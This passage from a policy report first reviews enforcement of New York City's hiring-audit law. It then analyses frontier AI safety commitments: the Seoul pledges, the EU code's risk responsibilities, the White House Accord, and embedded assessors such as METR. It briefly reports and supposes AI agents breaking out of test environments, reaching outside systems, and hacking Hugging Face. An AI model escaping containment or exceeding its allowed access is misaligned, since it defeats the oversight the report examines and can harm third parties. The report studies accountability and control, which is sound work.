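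The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. For example, it promised to train staff, check that employers renew their audits, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it refused to study why there were so few complaints, set up a process for finding breaches without relying on complaints, or investigate all 17 potential breaches. Because it received few complaints and did not actively look for breaches, it could hardly know whether non-compliance was widespread.

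Enforcement seems to have changed little at first. In 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, still described enforcement as quiet in August 2026, but thought it could tighten if the department carried out the recommendations. The department has since gained money and staff and become more aggressive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). This assessment covers all the department's work, including many other consumer and labour laws.

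### Definition, measurement and enforcement

Stricter enforcement would fix the failure to apply the law, but not the law's narrow definition or weak measure. Even if the department inspected every employer in the city and fined every breach, an employer whose software had an impact ratio of 0.33 would pay nothing if it had published the figure. An employer that gave the same software's score no more weight than an interview wouldn't need an audit.

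A better definition would depend on what the software does. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that turns data about applicants into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. The two employers with the same CV software would then have the same duty. But more employers would have to pay to audit tools that hardly affect their decisions, and the expense would be hardest on small firms.

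Auditors could improve measurement by reporting ratios at the cut-off the employer uses, including a range for missing data, and keeping each employer's results separate from the pool. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also want regulators to fully re-examine a small random sample of audited systems, because auditors currently depend on data from the company they audit.

Wright and colleagues think a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one, would improve the law, since a bad result currently has no direct consequence. But an employer could reach a minimum of 0.8 by inviting more women to interviews without hiring more. A minimum would also give employers with bad results another reason to claim that the law doesn't apply to them, so it would work badly without a wider definition of what the law covers and active enforcement.

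Wright and colleagues still see some benefit in the current law, because it makes employers and software companies measure outcomes and discuss whether they need these tools. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. This removes the software's bias, but whether it makes hiring fairer depends on the people who now screen applicants, and no law requires an audit of them.

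The city could first find out how many employers use these tools. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) ordered a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees. The city would learn more if every large employer declared each year which hiring tools it uses, how much weight it gives each result, and why it considers each tool covered or not. The department would then have a statement to check even from an employer that published no audit.

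## Case reports: safety commitments of the leading AI developers

New York's law applies to employers that use one kind of software. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, long had no comparable rules and wrote their own safety promises. Since 2024 the EU, the White House and the companies themselves have tried to turn those promises into duties that someone else can check. A case report can follow one promise closely from one document to the next, but most of these duties are so new that there is little record of companies keeping or breaking them.

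### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. Each company promised to assess its models for severe risks, to set out which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that limit. Each also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry it out.

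The promise to hold back a dangerous model is strict, but each company sets its own risk limit and nobody can penalise a company that ignores it. The clause on roles, which seems minor by comparison, was easier to turn into a checkable duty because an outsider can find out whether a company has put someone in charge.

### The European code of practice

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which other companies build into their own products. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their providers must assess and reduce that risk, but the Act contains little detail on how to do so.

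In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that supplies the detail. Thirteen independent experts drafted it at the Commission's invitation, with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers, campaign groups and others. Campaigners complained that model providers had separate workshops with the drafters. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is limited to models with systemic risk.

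Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Until a harmonised standard covers the same duties, a provider can rely on the code to show that it complies with the AI Act, but the code doesn't create a presumption of conformity as a cited harmonised standard does. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

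Breaking the code is not itself an offence, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach the underlying duties in the Act. These fines can be as high as those for high-risk systems.

### From "accountability" to four responsibilities

Under the OECD's fifth principle, those who build and run AI should answer for how it works. In Seoul, developers promised to assign roles and responsibilities for this. Measure 8.1 of the code goes further and requires a provider to allocate four specified responsibilities and describe them in the safety framework it gives to the Commission's AI Office.

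The table shows who would normally hold each responsibility under the code. The last column applies each responsibility to a hypothetical incident in which an AI agent breaks out of a test environment and reaches the internet.

| Responsibility | Usual holder | After the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | A committee of the board | Asks what went wrong and whether management's response is good enough |
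| Risk ownership | Executives such as the head of research | Repair the test environment and manage the response |
| Risk support and monitoring | An executive such as a chief risk officer | Tracks similar incidents and challenges a weak repair |
| Risk assurance | The head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate | Checks whether the new safeguards work and tells the board |

Keeping these people's roles separate matters more than their titles. Under the code's model arrangement, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. A head of research who wants to release a model next week has a reason to call the incident minor, and the risk officer should not have the same reason. American bank supervisors applied the same idea when they asked for "effective challenge" from people who had not built the model under review.

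Internal audit is the least familiar of these jobs in AI companies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a function that reports directly to the board, so that the managers whose work it examines can't suppress its findings. The paper recommends internal audit as a complement to outside evaluations, because an internal auditor can examine the whole company's risk management.

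The four responsibilities give outsiders more to check than the word "accountability" does, but they also narrow its meaning, because all four holders answer to someone inside the company. Other parts of the code require reports to the AI Office, including on serious incidents, so a regulator can also hold the company to account. Someone harmed by the escaped agent has no right to an answer from any of the four holders.

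### What the checklist adds

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which the EU Publications Office issued in October 2026, explains how to read this part of the code. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which most needs clarification, and turns it into a detailed checklist.

The report interprets the measure using three methods common in EU law: the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. A company that appoints a chief risk officer but never shows that person any test results has assigned the responsibility in the ordinary sense of the word, but it has defeated the rule's purpose. Under the EU law principle of *effet utile*, a rule should be read so that it has practical effect. The report also considers proportionality, which can justify simpler arrangements at a small provider,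 and practices from other safety-critical industries.

A checklist helps a company find a missing role before the AI Office does, and it gives both the same list to discuss. It has no legal force of its own, since the report interprets the code without amending it. A provider can disagree with an item and argue that it still meets Measure 8.1.

The report provides a checklist for Measure 8.1 but only sets priorities for Measures 8.2 and 8.3. Measure 8.2 requires providers to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture. A company could therefore fill all four roles but give its risk officer only two assistants and too little computing power to repeat a single test, and whether those resources were "appropriate" would be a matter of judgement. Allocating responsibilities also does not settle how much risk is acceptable.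 The code deals with that question elsewhere and largely leaves the answer to the provider.

### The White House Accord

The American commitments are much shorter. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the Seoul commitments, are not among the signatories. The document takes up two pages, one of them for signatures, and contains four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

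1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

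These layers resemble the four European responsibilities quite closely. The concern about hacking arose because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed tests in which models reached systems outside the test environment.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The table lists the deadlines from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and what an outsider could check.

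| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company says it has one |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company reveals it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only what the company publishes |
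| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | Whether the company says it took place |

The accord is easier to check than a general promise because it sets dates. Journalists can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is. But as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also only "aim" to hold the board meeting.

### Who writes the standards, and who pays the auditor

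The companies write the standards, which the White House calls "minimum internal standards for internal controls", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Mascellino reports that the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices together, so a common text may follow.

Oddly, a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have standards for the auditor to apply. This could help if the auditor criticises the draft standards, but it could also mean that the company picks an auditor before deciding what the auditor will examine. As with the two proctoring companies, one developer could let an agent try to leave its test environment in one run in 10,000 and another in one run in 100, and both auditors could truthfully report that the controls work as intended.

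Each company also hires its auditor, normally choosing and paying it, and the auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's board. Abbott and colleagues' model predicts few adverse findings under these conditions. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) criticises the accord for letting the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) is more favourable. Londono considers the accord in many ways a positive step because it offers a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions open. His view has some merit, because the companies know most about how their models fail and can agree on a control in weeks. The accord mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and a legislature could then copy rules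 the companies had already tried.

### What follows from a breach

The accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump also argued that it is "very hard" for an outsider to get into such complex models. The accord is not a binding requirement under this report's definition.

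A breach could still become expensive in other ways:

- State law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If a company writes its new minimum standards into that framework, breaking them could cost it money.
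- Lawsuits. Duball reports a class action against OpenAI over the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The plaintiffs say it is no defence that the AI acted autonomously.
- Political pressure. In October the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The government is also a large customer, and in its dispute with Anthropic it showed how far it will go against a supplier.

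The accord could also help the companies in court. If Edelman's theory holds for AI, judges may come to treat having a safety team, an auditor and a board committee as evidence of reasonable care, regardless of what the auditor found.

Meta refused to sign the European code, which helps a regulator enforce a law with large fines, but signed an accord that carries no fines. The risk of fines could explain the difference, but Meta may have had other reasons, since the code also covers copyright.

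### Assessors inside the companies

Two of the signatories had arranged outside assessments before the December deadlines. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes an arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces agreements with METR and three other organisations.

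| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Six METR staff; other evaluators have less access | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Right to publish | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports; other evaluators have more limited rights | Assessors publish independently |
| What the company can hold back | Narrow redactions | Confidential information; it can also ask for delays |

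Trump's argument that outsiders can hardly examine these models looks weaker because METR's staff began examining them about two weeks later. Employee-like access also lets an assessor examine more than the finished product. For instance, METR's staff might learn that engineers had warned about a test environment months before a model escaped from it, which no test of the model would reveal.

OpenAI's arrangement involves more organisations, so one assessor may notice what another misses. But the agreed scope can exclude the area with the problem, and a delay in publishing can make a report useless to customers. Suppose an assessor finds a flaw on 1 March and agrees to wait 60 days before publishing, and OpenAI releases the model on 15 March. The public would read about the flaw on 30 April, more than six weeks after the release. A short delay is reasonable if the flaw would help hackers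 and the company needs time to fix it.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison describes their access better than their authority. Bank examiners work for the government, and the bank cannot tell them to leave. METR's staff are at Anthropic at the company's invitation and cannot order it to change anything.

The accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", so Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to meet the December deadline with assessors they already have. A company might also meet it by hiring an accounting firm to check paperwork.

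### What standards bodies should leave to others

None of these texts came from a formal standards body, and Roberts and Ziosi think this is broadly right for the newest problems. They argue that bodies such as ISO should handle "trailing-edge" issues, where experts have largely settled on good practice, and that faster specialist bodies, such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes, should handle "leading-edge" ones.

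Part of the reason is that standards take a long time to write. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months, and a company that releases a model every three months would release six to twelve in that time. The other part is that standards bodies decide by consensus, so they can't standardise an answer that experts haven't agreed on. Researchers know a good deal about reducing bias in software that sorts people into categories, but they agree much less on what would make a language model's text fair.

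Roberts and Ziosi considered two alternatives. One was for newer bodies to replace the old ones, as happened with the internet, where ISO's standards lost to those of the Internet Engineering Task Force. But companies needed internet standards to make their products work together, while safety standards mainly protect outsiders, so companies have less reason to adopt them without pressure. Governments already rely on the traditional bodies, which also have certification schemes that can supply some of that pressure. The other alternative was for ISO to use its fast-track procedures more, but these are still slow for AI and allow less scrutiny, which makes it easier for companies to dominate the result.

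They therefore prefer a partnership in which a standard would require developers to test their models and a specialist body would supply the current test. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that publishes safety benchmarks, already has a formal link to the ISO/IEC committees. The committees' links with AI safety institutes seem weak.

Measure 8.1 fits this division well. Other industries have long separated the people who take risks from those who check them, so a standards body could write a lasting rule about that separation. METR or a safety institute should work out how to test whether an agent will break out of its environment, and the method may change every few months. The experts finished the European code in under ten months, which also supports the point about speed.

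The argument rests on one case, fairness in language models, which Roberts and Ziosi don't present as representative of every other issue. If the standards body requires a test and the specialists design it, there may still be no decision from either on what result is good enough. Under the American accord, the company decides that.

### The price of access

The main objection to relying on specialist bodies is that they depend on the companies they assess. Roberts and Ziosi consider it an advantage that such bodies work more closely with AI developers than ISO does, but this closeness also gives the developers influence. The Frontier Model Forum, one of the consortia they mention, was founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

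Assessors can depend on AI companies for more than money. METR has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free use of their models. It still needs the companies' permission for access, and an assessor that embarrasses a company may get less access under the next agreement. Ownership can also matter. Anthropic, for example, invested in Goodfire, which now assesses Anthropic's main rival.

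Formal standards bodies have this problem too. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that people backed by Big Tech's money spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Specialist assessors also have some power. Few people can do this work, so a company that drove METR away would have trouble finding a credible replacement, and others would ask why METR had left.

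An assessor's reputation protects it best when the public would notice if it stopped working with a developer. A legal right of access would protect it better. So would a fund that all developers pay into, with a regulator assigning the assessors, because no company could then punish a critical report by hiring a different assessor the next year. The EU's AI Act already provides part of this by letting the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and a provider can be fined for refusing access.
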